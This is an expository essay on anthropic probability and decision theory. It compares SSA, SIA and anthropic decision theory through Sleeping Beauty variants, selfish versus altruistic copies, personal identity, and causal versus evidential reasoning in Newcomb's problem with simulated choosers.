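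Someone who uses SSA and counts only the people in red jackets as observers learns nothing about the coin from her jacket, because at least one person was going to get one in either case. Her credence in heads remains 1/2. If she is selfish, the deal is worth

½(1 + *C*) − ½ = *C*/2,

so she accepts whenever *C* is above zero.

Before the toss, she had only a one-in-ten chance of getting a jacket if the coin landed heads. The expected value to her of a policy of accepting the deal was therefore

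½ × ⅒ × (1 + *C*) − ½,

which is negative whenever *C* is below 9. If *C* is 5, for example, the policy has an expected loss of 20 cents for each of the ten people. When they see their jackets, those who have them nonetheless think that accepting is worth $2.50.

Under SIA, the jacket is evidence for tails, because ten people have red jackets after tails and only one does after heads. Credence in heads falls to 1/11. A selfish person values the deal at (1 + *C*)/11 − 10/11 and accepts only if *C* is above 9, as she would have planned. SSA gives the same result if all ten people count as observers.

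This case avoids a difficulty that selfish agents face in the incubator. All ten people exist before the toss, so each can make a clear plan for herself without having to decide whose winnings to count. A selfish person who refuses to update departs from that plan.

The result is different if she cares about everyone's total winnings and is certain that the others will choose as she does. Without updating, she then accepts only if *C* is above 9, while with SIA she demands more than 99. But people who follow the same reasoning may still choose differently for reasons they aren't aware of. Suppose that her accepting the deal raises the probability that each of the others in a red jacket accepts by 50 percentage points. The lowest values of *C* at which she will accept are then between those in the first two rows:

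| What the person counts | Without updating | With SIA | Best advance plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only her own winnings | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Everyone's winnings, if the others' choices certainly match hers | 9 | 99 | 9 |
| Everyone's winnings, if her choice raises the chance of each matching choice by half | 4.5 | 54 | 9 |

In the last row, neither rule gives the right answer. Without updating, she gives too little weight to the nine other people, because her choice is only partial evidence about theirs. With SIA, she gives them full weight through her credence and then adds more for the correlation. For her credence to produce the planned choice, an evidential reasoner would have to adjust it to both how much she cares about the others and how strongly their choices correlate with hers.

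Refusing to update can also lead to a guaranteed loss. In a case by Conitzer, two Beauties share a bank account. One can wake only in a white room and the other only in a black room. There is a 1/4 chance that only the white room exists, a 1/4 chance that only the black room exists, and a 1/2 chance that both do. Each Beauty wakes at most once, so halfers and thirders agree that a Beauty who wakes should have credence 2/3 that both rooms exist.

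The stakes in Briggs's example also produce a sure loss here. Before the experiment, the Beauties accept a bet that wins $15 if there is one room and loses $15 if there are two. On waking, a Beauty can accept a bet that loses $20 if there is one room and wins $5 if there are two. If she expects the other Beauty to choose as she does, the second bet is worth ⅔ × $10 − ⅓ × $20 = 0 to her, so she accepts it if a small sweetener is added. The account is then down $5 whether there is one room or two. SSA doesn't prevent this loss, because the two Beauties see different colours and so are not strictly copies, although she treats their choices as linked.

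### Evidence for a credence without a bet

If bets can't show which credence is right, people who defend a particular credence need other arguments. DiGiovanni splits the problem into two questions. The first is how likely I am to be each of the observers in a world, given that I exist in it. The second is how likely I was to exist in that world.

One possible answer to the first question is that I am certain to be whoever I am. On that answer, finding myself in a given position tells me nothing except that somebody is in it, which leads to SSA with only the copies as observers. DiGiovanni thinks this has some merit. But he finds it at least as plausible that "I" refers to a first-person point of view, which could equally well have been that of any observer in the world. The weight of a world *w* is then

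P(*w*) × P(I exist in *w*) × (copies in *w* ÷ observers in *w*).

The answer to the second question determines which of the remaining rules applies. In the incubator with eight outsiders, if I was certain to exist either way, the weights for heads and tails are in the ratio 1/9 to 1/5. My credence in tails is then 9/14, the same as under SSA with everyone counted as an observer. If my chance of existing was instead proportional to the number of observers, we multiply the weights by 9 and 10 respectively. The ratio becomes 1 to 2, and my credence in tails is 2/3, as SIA requires.

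This derivation doesn't depend on what anyone wants or which decision theory they follow, but it isn't conclusive. DiGiovanni admits that the probability that I would exist is a strange quantity, and a commenter objected that he had given no argument for treating "I" as a point of view that could have belonged to anyone. Both objections concern the reasoning itself, so a person can assess them without asking how much she cares about her copies.

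Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, also argues for a credence without using bets. The argument targets halfers who, like David Lewis, update in the usual way when they learn the day. Ackermans supposes that Beauty dreams before the researchers wake her. While she is dreaming, her credence in heads is 1/2. When she wakes, she learns that the researchers have woken her today, which was less likely if the coin landed heads, so her credence in heads has to fall. With two further assumptions about what she believes while dreaming, it falls to 1/3. For example, she might dream on both days whichever way the coin lands, and give each combination of day and result a probability of 1/4. Waking then rules out Tuesday with heads and leaves the other three combinations with 1/3 each.

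Elga's original argument for thirding was also of this kind. Halfers can dispute the assumptions about dreams, or about what Beauty should believe once she knows it is Monday, but pointing out that Beauty reasons evidentially doesn't answer either argument.

### Whose choices to count

Recent discussion of the calculator bet has moved from the agent's credence to whose choices she treats as linked with hers. Christiano's calculation includes only the copies whose calculators showed "true". Commenters on his post point out that copies who saw "false" are in a very similar position. If those copies can make the corresponding bet against X, an agent may expect them to accept whenever she does. Then 0.99*N* copies win $1 and 0.01*N* copies lose *L*, whether X is true or false, so the highest stake worth accepting is $99, whatever her credence in X.

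Counting more people doesn't always help. In an example from the same discussion, an agent thinks that two mathematical statements each have an independent 50% chance of being true. She wins a bet if both are true. Half of her copies try to prove the first statement and half the second, and everyone whose statement is true succeeds. When she proves hers, her credence that both are true rises from 1/4 to 1/2. She also reasons that twice as many copies will be betting if both are true, since the other half will have found proofs too. If she expects them all to choose alike, she would risk $2 to win $1, although in advance the policy is worth following only at even odds or better. She would have avoided the mistake by counting only the copies who proved the same statement.

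The example has the same structure as Conitzer's white and black rooms but extends the problem from observations to proofs. An evidential reasoner who wants to follow the best advance plan may therefore have to ignore what she works out as well as what she sees. Another comment extends Christiano's argument to all non-causal decision theories that use updated beliefs. By contrast, a causal reasoner who can't make commitments has to update to bet sensibly, because with a credence of 1/2 in X she would never risk more than $1 to win $1.

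In *Lukas Finnveden's Shortform*, a collection of short posts with replies, Finnveden called these results "dumb and surely-avoidable accounting errors". He is sympathetic to EDT, but in 2026 he wrote that the results had made him less happy with it. The obvious remedy, choosing every act by one's original probabilities and never changing them, requires a complete and consistent set of original probabilities, which no real person has. A person has to reason and learn to construct one, and the argument about proofs suggests that even this may lead her to count some evidence twice.

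One reply to Finnveden defends the bet at about 9,801 to 1. Suppose a single person uses the calculator. If its answer is right, there is a 99% chance that someone then makes *N* copies of her, and if it is wrong, the chance is 1%. When she sees "true", she learns that X is probably true and that there are probably many copies of her. She should therefore be willing to bet at odds of 99² to 1, and according to the reply, Christiano's case is no different.

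The best advance plan distinguishes the two cases. With a single calculator, the person sees "true" in 99% of the worlds in which X is true and in only 1% of the worlds in which it is false. The chance of copying multiplies this ratio by another 99, so for large *N* a planner would also set the limit at about $9,801. In Christiano's universe, some copies see "true" whether or not X is true, so the planner's ratio depends only on how many of them do and includes only one factor of 99. The reply gives a case in which the high odds are correct, but it doesn't show that they are correct for the original bet.

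Another reply is that an evidential reasoner's choice is evidence about the choices of a much larger group, the many agents across a big universe who bet on questions they know very little about. If she bets at ordinary odds, this suggests that they do too, which is better for the group than if they all double counted. Finnveden thinks this may be right but finds it unsatisfying because it depends on most such bets being small compared with the universe. If one decision were important enough and everyone faced it at once, EDT might still recommend double counting.

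The selfish agent doesn't value the winnings of the people her choice is linked with, however many there are, so she can keep updating in the ordinary way and risk $99 on the calculator's answer.

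## What a selfish agent values once it has been copied

A selfish copy counts only her own winnings, but in the incubator it isn't obvious which winnings are hers. When she thinks about the heads world, she may regard its only inhabitant as herself, because that person would be exactly like her. It is also consistent with selfishness for her to think that the machine could have made someone else instead, whose losses wouldn't matter to her.

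In *Anthropic decision theory*, Armstrong (2011) gave every selfish copy the average copy-altruist's price of 1/2. In the 2017 version, he says that selfishness is harder to define than altruism and that the price is 2/3 under one definition.

### Two names and three worlds

To distinguish the definitions, Armstrong names the copies Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, who are identical apart from these labels. Both exist if the coin lands tails, but only one exists if it lands heads, and she is equally likely to be either. The ordinary probabilities are therefore 1/4 for Beauty alone, 1/4 for Snow White alone and 1/2 for both.

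A physically selfish Beauty cares only about Beauty. If Snow White is the only person in the world, Beauty has nothing to gain or lose there. A psychologically selfish Beauty also cares only about herself when both exist, but when there is just one person she cares about that person, whatever her name. If every copy buys the coupon at £*x*, the outcomes have these values for Beauty:

| World | Probability | Total altruist | Average altruist | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
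|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2(1 − *x*) | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |

For the physically selfish Beauty, buying is worth

¼(−*x*) + ¼ × 0 + ½(1 − *x*) = ½ − ¾*x*,

so she pays up to 2/3. For the psychologically selfish Beauty, it is worth

¼(−*x*) + ¼(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*,

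so she pays up to 1/2. Snow White's values follow the same pattern with the names exchanged, so a copy who doesn't know her own name can still work out her price.

The psychologically selfish column is identical to the average altruist's, as the 2011 argument assumed. The physically selfish copy's expected value is exactly half the total altruist's. Halving every value doesn't change which choice is best, so these two also pay the same price. The factor of two matters only to a copy with mixed motives. A copy who weights total and average altruism equally pays up to 60p, while one who weights physical selfishness and average altruism equally pays up to about 57p.

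The value of zero for the world without Beauty is arbitrary. Any other constant would give the same price, because it would add the same amount to the value of buying and of refusing. The constant would matter only if her choice affected whether she existed.

When everyone exists however the coin lands, the two kinds of selfishness agree. A commenter on an earlier post by Armstrong described a game with ten players, in which heads makes one of them a decider and tails makes nine of them deciders. A decider who says "yea" receives $100 after heads and $1,000 after tails, and one who says "nay" receives $700 either way. For a selfish player, a policy of saying "yea" is worth

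½ × ⅒ × $100 + ½ × 9/10 × $1,000 = $455

in advance, compared with $350 for "nay". Armstrong pointed out that an average utilitarian who counts all ten players gets the same two figures. A player who isn't a decider wins nothing, but she still exists, so nobody needs to ask whether a decider in another world would have been her.

### Theories of personal identity

Armstrong connects the two definitions with philosophers' accounts of what makes someone the same person over time. Even a selfish agent must care about some future version of herself, since otherwise she would have no reason to decide anything. She may care about whoever has her body (the physical view, for which he cites Eric Olson) or about whoever continues her mental life (the psychological view, for which he cites Mark Johnston). On both views, the other copy after tails is a different person. If the heads world contains someone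 with the same mind in a different body, the views differ on whether that person is her.

The difference also appears in cases that involve no coin toss. Suppose a teleporter scans a traveller, builds an exact copy of her in another city and destroys the original. A psychologically selfish traveller steps in willingly, while a physically selfish one may refuse because she expects to die.

One argument for the psychological view is that we would probably not care any less about a friend if we learned that she was a perfect copy of someone who had never existed. It would be odd to apply a stricter test to ourselves.

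Each view gives the same price in Sleeping Beauty as before, but partly for a different reason. Monday's Beauty and Tuesday's Beauty share a body, so if Beauty cares about whoever has her body, she cares about both wakings. She adds up their winnings and, planning on Sunday, sets a maximum price of 2/3. If she instead values only wakings that she remembers or that will remember her, then at each waking after tails she cares only about that waking. Her maximum price is then 1/2, like the average altruist's, because a waking after heads would count as her in any case.

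Other accounts of identity give different prices. On one view, a person survives if she has one successor but not if she has two. If the researchers copied Beauty after tails instead of waking her twice, and she held this view, she would expect on Sunday to survive only after heads. She would then pay nothing for the coupon, since it pays only when she is gone. Identity might also be a matter of degree. If a copy gives a fraction *s* of her usual concern to the other person who might exist alone after heads, her price is 2/(3 + *s*), which is about 67p when *s* is 0, 57p when it is 1/2, and 50p when it is 1.

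Armstrong thinks we should start from a selfish agent's preferences and infer a useful concept of identity from them, rather than use a correct theory of identity to determine what she wants. The concept may differ from one agent to another. He therefore defines physical and psychological selfishness by the values in the table and leaves aside the dispute about identity.

### Learning the room number

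Wei Dai had already raised a problem for the price of 1/2. In his example, there is one person in Room 1 after heads, and there are two copies in Rooms 1 and 2 after tails. We tell a selfish copy that she is in Room 1 and offer her a ticket that pays $1 on heads. The rule that gave 1/2 for the first coupon seems to give 50 cents for this ticket too, because someone is in Room 1 whichever way the coin lands. Dai objected that if she would pay both prices, someone could make a guaranteed profit from her.

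However, she would have set a different price in advance. In a reply to Dai, Armstrong considered how she would value, before learning her room, a plan to buy the ticket if she was in Room 1. After heads, she gains 1 − *x*. After tails, she has only a one-half chance of being the one who pays, so her expected loss is *x*/2. She would therefore plan to pay up to 2/3 of a dollar, but once she knows she is in Room 1, she will pay only 50 cents.

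A bookmaker can exploit the change. Before the copy knows her room, he sells her the heads ticket for 60 cents and agrees to cancel the sale if she is in Room 2. He also offers a side bet that pays her 1 cent if she is in Room 1 and costs her 3 cents if she is in Room 2. By her values that bet is fair, because it gains 1 cent after heads and loses an average of 1 cent after tails. If she learns that she is in Room 1, he buys the ticket back for 55 cents, which is more than she now thinks it is worth. In total, she loses 4 cents if she is in Room 1 and 3 cents if she is in Room 2.

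Armstrong replied that the news changes both what a selfish copy knows and what she wants. Before she hears it, her utility in the tails world is the average of what the copies in the two rooms get. Afterwards, it is only what the copy in Room 1 gets. She will keep to the price of 2/3 if she can commit to it beforehand. Armstrong accepts that others may be able to exploit her if she can't.

Learning a fact about one's location does not usually change one's values. Someone who learns that her train leaves from platform 4 starts walking there, but she wants to catch the train as much as before. The supposed change in values also matches the halfer's problem on learning that it is Monday. The selfish copy's planned price of 2/3 corresponds to updating in the usual way, and her later price of 1/2 corresponds to refusing to update. A thirder avoids the problem because she plans to pay 50 cents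 if she is in Room 1 and still pays 50 cents when she learns that she is. A physically selfish copy would do the same if the machine were equally likely to make either named person after heads.

### An observer in every cell

A later argument for 2/3 is meant to derive the selfish copy's price without using the probability that she is any particular person. Suppose there are two cells, B and C, with an observer waiting in each before the coin toss. After heads, one person appears in a cell chosen at random. After tails, one person appears in each cell. An observer has no stake of her own in the bet, but wants whoever appears in her cell to do well from it.

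An observer who sees someone appear can update in the ordinary way. The appearance was certain after tails but had only a 1/2 chance after heads, so her credence in tails rises to 2/3. She should advise the person to pay up to 2/3 for the coupon. Since that person has the same information about the coin and the observer wants what the person wants, it seems that the person should follow the advice.

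One objection is that the advice depends on how many observers there are. If an observer existed only where a person did, she would learn nothing about the coin from seeing someone, and with the ordinary probabilities she would recommend paying at most 50p. If the heads world had 50 cells and 50 observers but still one person, an observer who saw someone would have strong evidence of tails, and might recommend paying up to about 98p. Defenders of the argument can reply that the number of observers must be the same after heads and tails. If it varies with the coin, the observers are in the same position as the copies, and we learn nothing by consulting them.

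A more serious difficulty is that the argument assumes the observer in an empty cell doesn't care how the person in the other cell does. If she wanted the nearest person to make money, she would calculate ¼(−*x*) + ¼(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*) when planning her advice before the toss, and recommend paying no more than £0.50. If she wanted the nearest person to lose money, the two heads terms would cancel, and she would recommend any price up to the full £1. The person in the occupied cell has the same evidence in all three cases.

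We therefore need a rule for choosing which observer to take advice from. Plausibly, the observer's values should match mine in every world where I exist and stay constant in every world where I don't. This rule excludes the observers who recommend 1/2 and £1, but it also assumes physical selfishness. A physically selfish copy can therefore reach 2/3 by ordinary updating from an outside point of view. The argument gives a psychologically selfish copy no reason to change her mind, because she does care about the person who would have been there in her place.

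An egoist can also defend 1/2 by rejecting the idea that her cell determines who she is. She cares about money in cell B only if she is the one who has it. If the coin had landed the other way, a different person might have been in that cell, and being in the same cell would not have made that person her.

The egoist contrasts this with a case in which her possible selves share a past. Suppose a predictor asks her for money after a coin lands tails, and would have given her much more after heads if he had expected her to pay. She would pay, because both possible futures belong to the same earlier person, who gains overall from being someone who pays. The possible people in the incubator have no earlier person in common. She feels no closer to the person who might have been in cell B than to her neighbour in cell C, and she can't win money from either of them. She concludes that she should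 act as an average copy-altruist would.

She is right that being in the same cell is a poor test of being the same person. But she still doesn't know how the coin landed, so she has to decide how much weight to give each person she might be. Giving equal weight to heads and tails leads to 1/2, and giving equal weight to the three possible people leads to 2/3. The lack of a shared past is not a reason to choose one weighting over the other.

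### When the cell number changes the price

Telling each copy which cell she is in can change what a psychologically selfish copy is willing to pay for the coupon, even though it pays the same in either cell and a copy was as likely to appear in B as in C.

Before the announcement, she counts the only person after heads as herself, whichever cell that person is in, because the two would be exactly alike. When she hears "you are in cell B", this is no longer true. A person alone in cell C would have heard "you are in cell C", so her mind would be slightly different. If our copy requires an exact match, she now ignores that world. Her calculation becomes

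¼(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*),

and her price rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If she had heard "cell C", it would have risen to 2/3 as well.

She can therefore predict that she will soon be willing to pay more, whatever she hears. Before the announcement, someone could offer her 55p to promise to hand over £1 if the coin landed tails. She would accept, because she thinks the promise costs her only 50p. After the announcement she would pay 60p to get out of it, losing 5p overall in either cell, whether the coin landed heads or tails. A physically selfish copy would pay up to £2/3 both before and after the announcement, so nobody can exploit her this way.

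The psychologically selfish copy could protect herself from the trader by committing in advance to the price of 1/2. But people usually keep a commitment that hurts them in one situation because it makes a gain possible in another. Here, whether she hears that her cell is B or C, she will wish the commitment let her buy at 60p.

She is inconsistent because before the announcement she gives full weight to the person in the heads world, whether that person is in B or C, but afterwards she gives full weight to one of these possibilities and none to the other. If she had given each possibility half weight from the start, her price would have been 2/3 all along, the same as if she were physically selfish.

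She could instead keep caring about whoever in the heads world is most like her, even if that person has heard a different letter. The philosopher Robert Nozick defended a similar idea about identity over time, on which a later person is me if she is my closest continuer. If our copy also treats that person's choice as linked with hers, her price stays at 1/2. She then has to explain what she would want if two people were equally like her, and why someone similar matters to her only in worlds where she is absent.

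Halfers face the same choice when they update their beliefs. If a halfer updates on the fact that she is in cell B, which had a 1/2 chance after either heads or tails, her credence in tails stays at 1/2. If she updates only on the fact that someone is in cell B, which was certain after tails but had a 1/2 chance after heads, her credence in tails rises to 2/3. Briggs's halfer in the red room updates in the second way.

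### Caring only about worlds where I exist

Physically selfish copies ignore any world that doesn't contain them. An altruist could do the same, caring about everyone's winnings but only in worlds where she exists.

Suppose that Beauty values total winnings in this conditional way. She gives no weight to the world in which Snow White is alone, so buying the coupon is worth

¼ × 0 + ¼(−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − (5/4)*x*,

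and she pays up to 4/5. If she values average winnings on the same condition, she pays up to 2/3.

| What the copy cares about | Price if she cares about every world | Price if she cares only about worlds where she exists |
|---|---|---|
| Total winnings | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| Average winnings | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Only the winnings of the person with her label | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The last column gives the prices an evidential reasoner pays when she uses SIA. They are too high for an ordinary copy-altruist, but a conditional altruist, whose concern depends on her own existence, would have chosen them in advance. At 75p, a policy of buying has an expected loss of 12.5p by the ordinary total altruist's values and an expected gain of 6.25p by the conditional altruist's. The 18.75p difference is the other person's expected loss when she is alone, which the conditional altruist doesn't count.

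These preferences also explain why a physically selfish copy can pay up to 2/3 for the coupon. She is an even mixture of an altruist and a rival who both ignore worlds without them, and that altruist pays up to 4/5. Averaging the altruist's 1 − (5/4)*x* with the rival's −¼*x* gives ½ − ¾*x*, which is positive up to 2/3. Someone might object that no selfish copy could pay that much, because Armstrong treats a psychologically selfish Beauty as an even mixture of a total altruist, who pays no more than 2/3, and Sleeping Anti-Beauty, a rival who pays nothing. That rules out a price of 2/3 only for the psychologically selfish Beauty, since the physically selfish copy is a mixture of different attitudes.

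Conditional altruism is hard to defend as a moral outlook. A parent who buys life insurance cares what happens to her children after she dies, and most altruists would think it strange to care about a stranger's losses only if they themselves had been born. But an agent may act on this attitude without holding it. Once a copy finds that she exists, she can rule out every world that doesn't contain her, and ordinary and conditional altruists agree about all the worlds that remain. They pay different prices only if the ordinary altruist still gives weight to a world she knows isn't actual, as the best advance plan requires. DiGiovanni sees no reason to do so without a prior commitment, so on his view an evidential reasoner who uses SIA could pay up to 4/5 with ordinary altruistic values.

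### Values or credences under another name

ADT replaces self-locating credences with values. How this works is clear enough for altruists, since total and average welfare are different goals that people disagree about even when nobody has a copy. It is less clear for selfish agents, because physical and psychological selfishness recommend the same choices in a life with one body and one continuous stream of memories. Once the agent has been copied, they differ over the coupon just as SIA and SSA do.

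The match with SIA and SSA holds for any number of copies. Suppose there are *M* possible people, and the machine makes one of them at random after heads and *N* after tails. A physically selfish agent has a 1/*M* chance of being made after heads and an *N*/*M* chance after tails. She therefore gives tails *N* times the weight of heads, as under SIA, and pays up to *N*/(*N* + 1). A psychologically selfish copy pays 1/2 for any *N*, as if she used SSA.

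When we priced the coupon with self-locating credences, the table needed only one row for selfish copies. Each copy knew that she existed, so if the coin had landed heads, she had to be the only person there, and both kinds of selfishness gave the same result. ADT doesn't use self-locating credences, so we need two kinds of selfishness to get two prices for her.

A bet for chocolate makes the suspicion clearer. Suppose a copy wants only to eat as much chocolate as she can, and a bet on tails would win her one bar. If she thinks she is equally likely to be any of the three possible people, she should pay up to 2/3 of a bar for the bet. If she thinks she has a 1/2 chance of being the person in the heads world, she should pay up to 1/2. The natural description is that she has the same desire in both cases but different beliefs about where she is. Under ADT, she must instead want something different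 in each case, although she would describe her wish in the same words. A defender of ADT can reply that the two cases differ only in whether she uses SIA or SSA, since the coin, the rooms and the copies are the same, and he doubts that this choice has any meaning of its own.

The physically selfish calculation also gives Beauty a 1/2 chance of existing if the coin lands heads, and this probability is as hard to interpret as any self-locating credence. DiGiovanni's derivation of SIA depends on the same probability. We can imagine choosing without knowing who we will be, behind what the philosopher John Rawls called a veil of ignorance, but Armstrong thinks it unclear whether we can extend the veil to not knowing whether we will exist.

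Suppose the machine always creates Beauty and adds Snow White only after tails. A physically selfish Beauty who knew her name would pay up to £1/2, because she exists either way. A physically selfish Snow White who knew hers would pay up to £1, because she exists only when the coupon pays out. A copy who doesn't know her name has to combine the two cases. Adding the two expected values, (½ − *x*) + ½(1 − *x*), again gives a price of £2/3, but the equal weights are an assumption about how much each possible identity should count, and they don't follow from her selfishness. The need for this assumption was hidden in the original version because the machine chose at random who would exist after heads.

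Still, the two kinds of selfishness are not just SIA and SSA under other names. They can come in degrees, as when a copy cares partly about a similar person. They also cover worlds in which the agent doesn't exist, which a self-locating credence gives no weight because an agent who has one already knows that she exists. And two people can more plausibly differ over whether an exact replacement would matter to them than over the probability of tails when they share all their evidence.

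One extension of ordinary selfishness may still be better than the other. People who agree that sparrows, crows and pigeons are birds may disagree about whether a penguin is one, but one side can still have the better account of what a bird is. Similarly, there may be a best account of what it is to care about oneself, even if everyday life never forced anyone to find it. Finding it would be a discovery about selfishness and would give a copy no information about how the coin had landed.

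The teleporter case most clearly separates what an agent believes from what she values. A traveller about to step in knows who she is, where she is and what the machine will do, and her beliefs about these things are the same under SIA and SSA. She still has to decide whether she cares about the person who steps out in the other city as she cares about herself.

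## Whether a causal reasoner who may be a copy has reason to cooperate

A causal reasoner ignores what her choice reveals about her copies' choices, so she usually refuses a sacrifice that is worthwhile only if they make it too. But if she doesn't know which copy she is, she may be the one whose act produces the benefit. Some writers conclude that she then has a causal reason to cooperate, but their argument works only if she cares about the person who receives that benefit.

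### Newcomb's problem and the simulated chooser

The argument began with Newcomb's problem, which Nozick introduced in print in 1969. A person faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or both. Before she arrived, a highly accurate predictor guessed her choice and put the million in the opaque box only if he expected her to take that box alone.

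Suppose the predictor is right with probability *R*, whichever choice she makes. An evidential reasoner values taking one box at $1,000,000*R* and taking both at $1,000,000(1 − *R*) + $1,000, so she takes one box whenever *R* is above 0.5005. A causal reasoner takes both boxes, because the opaque box is already full or empty and taking both gives her $1,000 more in either case.

In *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that a person could base her choice on anything in her past, such as whether the names of a childhood summer camp and a counsellor she disliked have an odd number of letters. To predict that choice, he argues, the predictor would need a model of her so detailed that it amounted to a second copy of her. As she stands in front of the boxes, she therefore can't tell whether she is the real person or the model. If she is the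 model, her choice determines whether the predictor fills the box. Aaronson would take one box for this reason, though he denies that the future affects the past.

The statistician Radford Neal had reached the same idea independently. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), he says he wrote a paper about it twenty years earlier and the journal *Mind* rejected it. His argument assumes a functionalist view of consciousness, on which a sufficiently detailed simulation of someone's thoughts is itself a conscious being.

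Cooper and colleagues put numbers on the argument. Suppose the chooser thinks it equally likely that she is the simulation or the real person. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to add $1,000,000. If she is the real person, it costs her $1,000. For a causal reasoner, the advantage of taking one box is therefore

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

With these payoffs, taking one box is better if she thinks the chance that she is the simulation is more than 1 in 1,001.

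Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, gets the same figure and shows that it doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy. For an evidential reasoner, the advantage of taking one box is $999,000 × *R*, which is almost twice the causal figure if the predictor is nearly perfect. The causal figure measures what one chooser's act adds. There are two choosers, and if both take one box instead of two, the real person gains 2 × $499,500.

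### Whose money the simulation wants

This calculation counts the million as a gain for the chooser even if she is the simulation. But a simulation never gets to spend the money, because the predictor puts it in the real person's box.

When a reader asked about simulated worlds, Aaronson replied that even someone living in one has the goal, "by assumption", of maximising what the person in the real world earns. Neal (2006) supposes either that the simulation has sympathy for the real person or that she had always meant to give the money to charity, in which case her preference is non-indexical.

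An indexically selfish chooser has neither motive. If she is the simulation, the predictor will presumably switch her off soon after she chooses, and nothing she does will make her richer. If she is the real person, leaving the transparent box costs her $1,000. Taking one box therefore has an expected cost of $500, and a causal reasoner takes both. Neal accepts this result for a chooser who, if she were the simulation, would not care about the real person's winnings. He adds that an evidential reasoner with the same preferences would still take one box.

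Very little concern is enough to change the causal reasoner's mind. Suppose that, if she is the simulation, she values each dollar the real person receives as much as *w* dollars of her own. The advantage of taking one box is then

½ × $1,000,000*w* − ½ × $1,000,

which is positive when *w* is above 0.001. She only has to value a dollar for the real person at more than a tenth of a cent. The table compares her with an evidential reasoner who faces a perfect predictor:

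| Weight on the real person's money, *w* | Advantage of one box under CDT | Advantage of one box under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (indexically selfish) | −$500 | $499,500 |
| 0.001 | $0 | about $500,000 |
| 0.5 | $249,500 | $749,250 |
| 1 | $499,500 | $999,000 |

The figure $499,500 appears twice because a fully sympathetic causal reasoner and a selfish evidential reasoner each count the million in one of the two positions. The causal reasoner counts it if she is the simulation, because she would cause the predictor to add it. The evidential reasoner counts it if she is the real person, because she would expect to find it in the box.

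The simulation's fate after she chooses could also matter to her. When Aaronson repeated his solution in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, one reader asked what the simulated person would find when she opened the box, and another asked why the predictor wouldn't just end the simulation at that point. If the simulation continued and she could enjoy simulated money, a selfish causal reasoner would have even more reason to take both boxes. The contents of the simulated boxes would be as fixed as those of the real ones, so taking one box would lose her $1,000 whether she was real or simulated.

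Her preferences also matter much more than the rule she uses for self-locating credences. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor who is right only 75% of the time because he tosses a coin first. On heads he fills the box at random, and on tails he simulates the chooser and fills the box according to the simulation's choice. If only the copies count as observers, her credence in being the simulation is 1/4 under SSA and 1/3 under SIA. A causal reasoner then takes one box if *w* is above 0.003 under SSA or 0.002 under SIA. If *w* is zero, she has no reason to leave the $1,000, whatever her credence in being the simulation.

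### Can a simulation be indifferent to the original?

Neal thinks it would be bizarre for a simulation not to care about the real person, since their thoughts are nearly identical and the simulation is never sure that she isn't that person. He also doubts that such indifference is coherent. He argues that a person's identity changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me", and not about people who closely resemble her, would have no concern for her own future self. Since every decision is about the future, this kind of egoism would give her no goal to pursue.

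But a selfish person can care about her future self for a reason other than resemblance. If she cares because they share a body, a simulation of her running on a computer has no selfish reason to care what happens to someone in another room.

If mental continuity matters instead, Neal has a better case. The real person will soon have the thoughts that the simulation is having now, and will go on living after the simulation ends. The simulation is in much the same position as the traveller whose original body the teleporter destroys. Someone who would step into the teleporter without fear might regard the real person's million as her own future money, and so have a selfish reason to take one box. This depends on the simulation ending, because if both of them survive and go their separate ways, each has her own future to care about.

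Carlsmith, by contrast, finds a selfish simulation understandable. She faces a bleak future whatever she does, so she has no reason to care about the boxes. He says that anyone who thinks she ought to care about the real person is criticising her preferences, which decision theorists usually take as given when they ask what an agent should do. He accepts that CDT lets a chooser who cares about her copies take one box when the predictor uses simulations, but says this doesn't help choosers who lack that concern.

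### Predictors who don't simulate anyone

Even a causal reasoner who cares about the real person needs some reason to think she may be a simulation before she takes one box. Neal describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor is right 80% of the time. The predictor might use church membership lists, library loans or bowling scores, which happen to correlate with people's choices. An evidential reasoner takes one box, because 80% is well above the 50.05% accuracy needed for one box to have the higher expected payoff. A causal reasoner takes both, because nobody has simulated her and her choice has no effect on the town's records.

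Neal thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulation, which may be impossible even in principle, while moderately accurate prediction would not. His causal reasoner therefore takes one box when the predictor is almost always right and two when he is right 80% of the time. The calculation of $499,500 would be the same at either level of accuracy, so her choice depends on how the predictor makes his predictions.

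One of Aaronson's readers pointed out that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could check whether a person knew and accepted it. The predictor would then no longer need to simulate anyone, so the causal reason for taking one box would disappear.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that the chooser might identify with the prediction anyway. On this view, whether she should think she might be some entity depends only on how that entity behaves or functions. If a prediction will match her choice exactly, she should treat it as if it were a copy of her. This would extend the causal argument to predictors who run no simulation, but in Neal's town it might require her to take seriously the possibility that she is part of a calculation about bowling scores. It also gives a selfish chooser no new reason to cooperate, because she has no more reason to enrich someone else if she is a prediction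 than if she is a simulation.

More simulations can create a further difficulty for a causal reasoner, even if she fully shares the real person's interests. Neal imagines a predictor who runs three simulations and follows the majority. The chooser thinks she has a 3/4 chance of being one of them. Her choice then matters only if the other two disagree. If each of the others takes one box with probability *p*, the advantage of taking one box is

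¾ × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 − ¼ × $1,000.

This is zero when *p* is about 0.99983. Neal shows that randomising with this probability is also the best policy to choose in advance, worth eight cents more than always taking one box. Because the real person and the simulations do slightly better by randomising separately, he concludes that they are not a single person who must always make the same choice.

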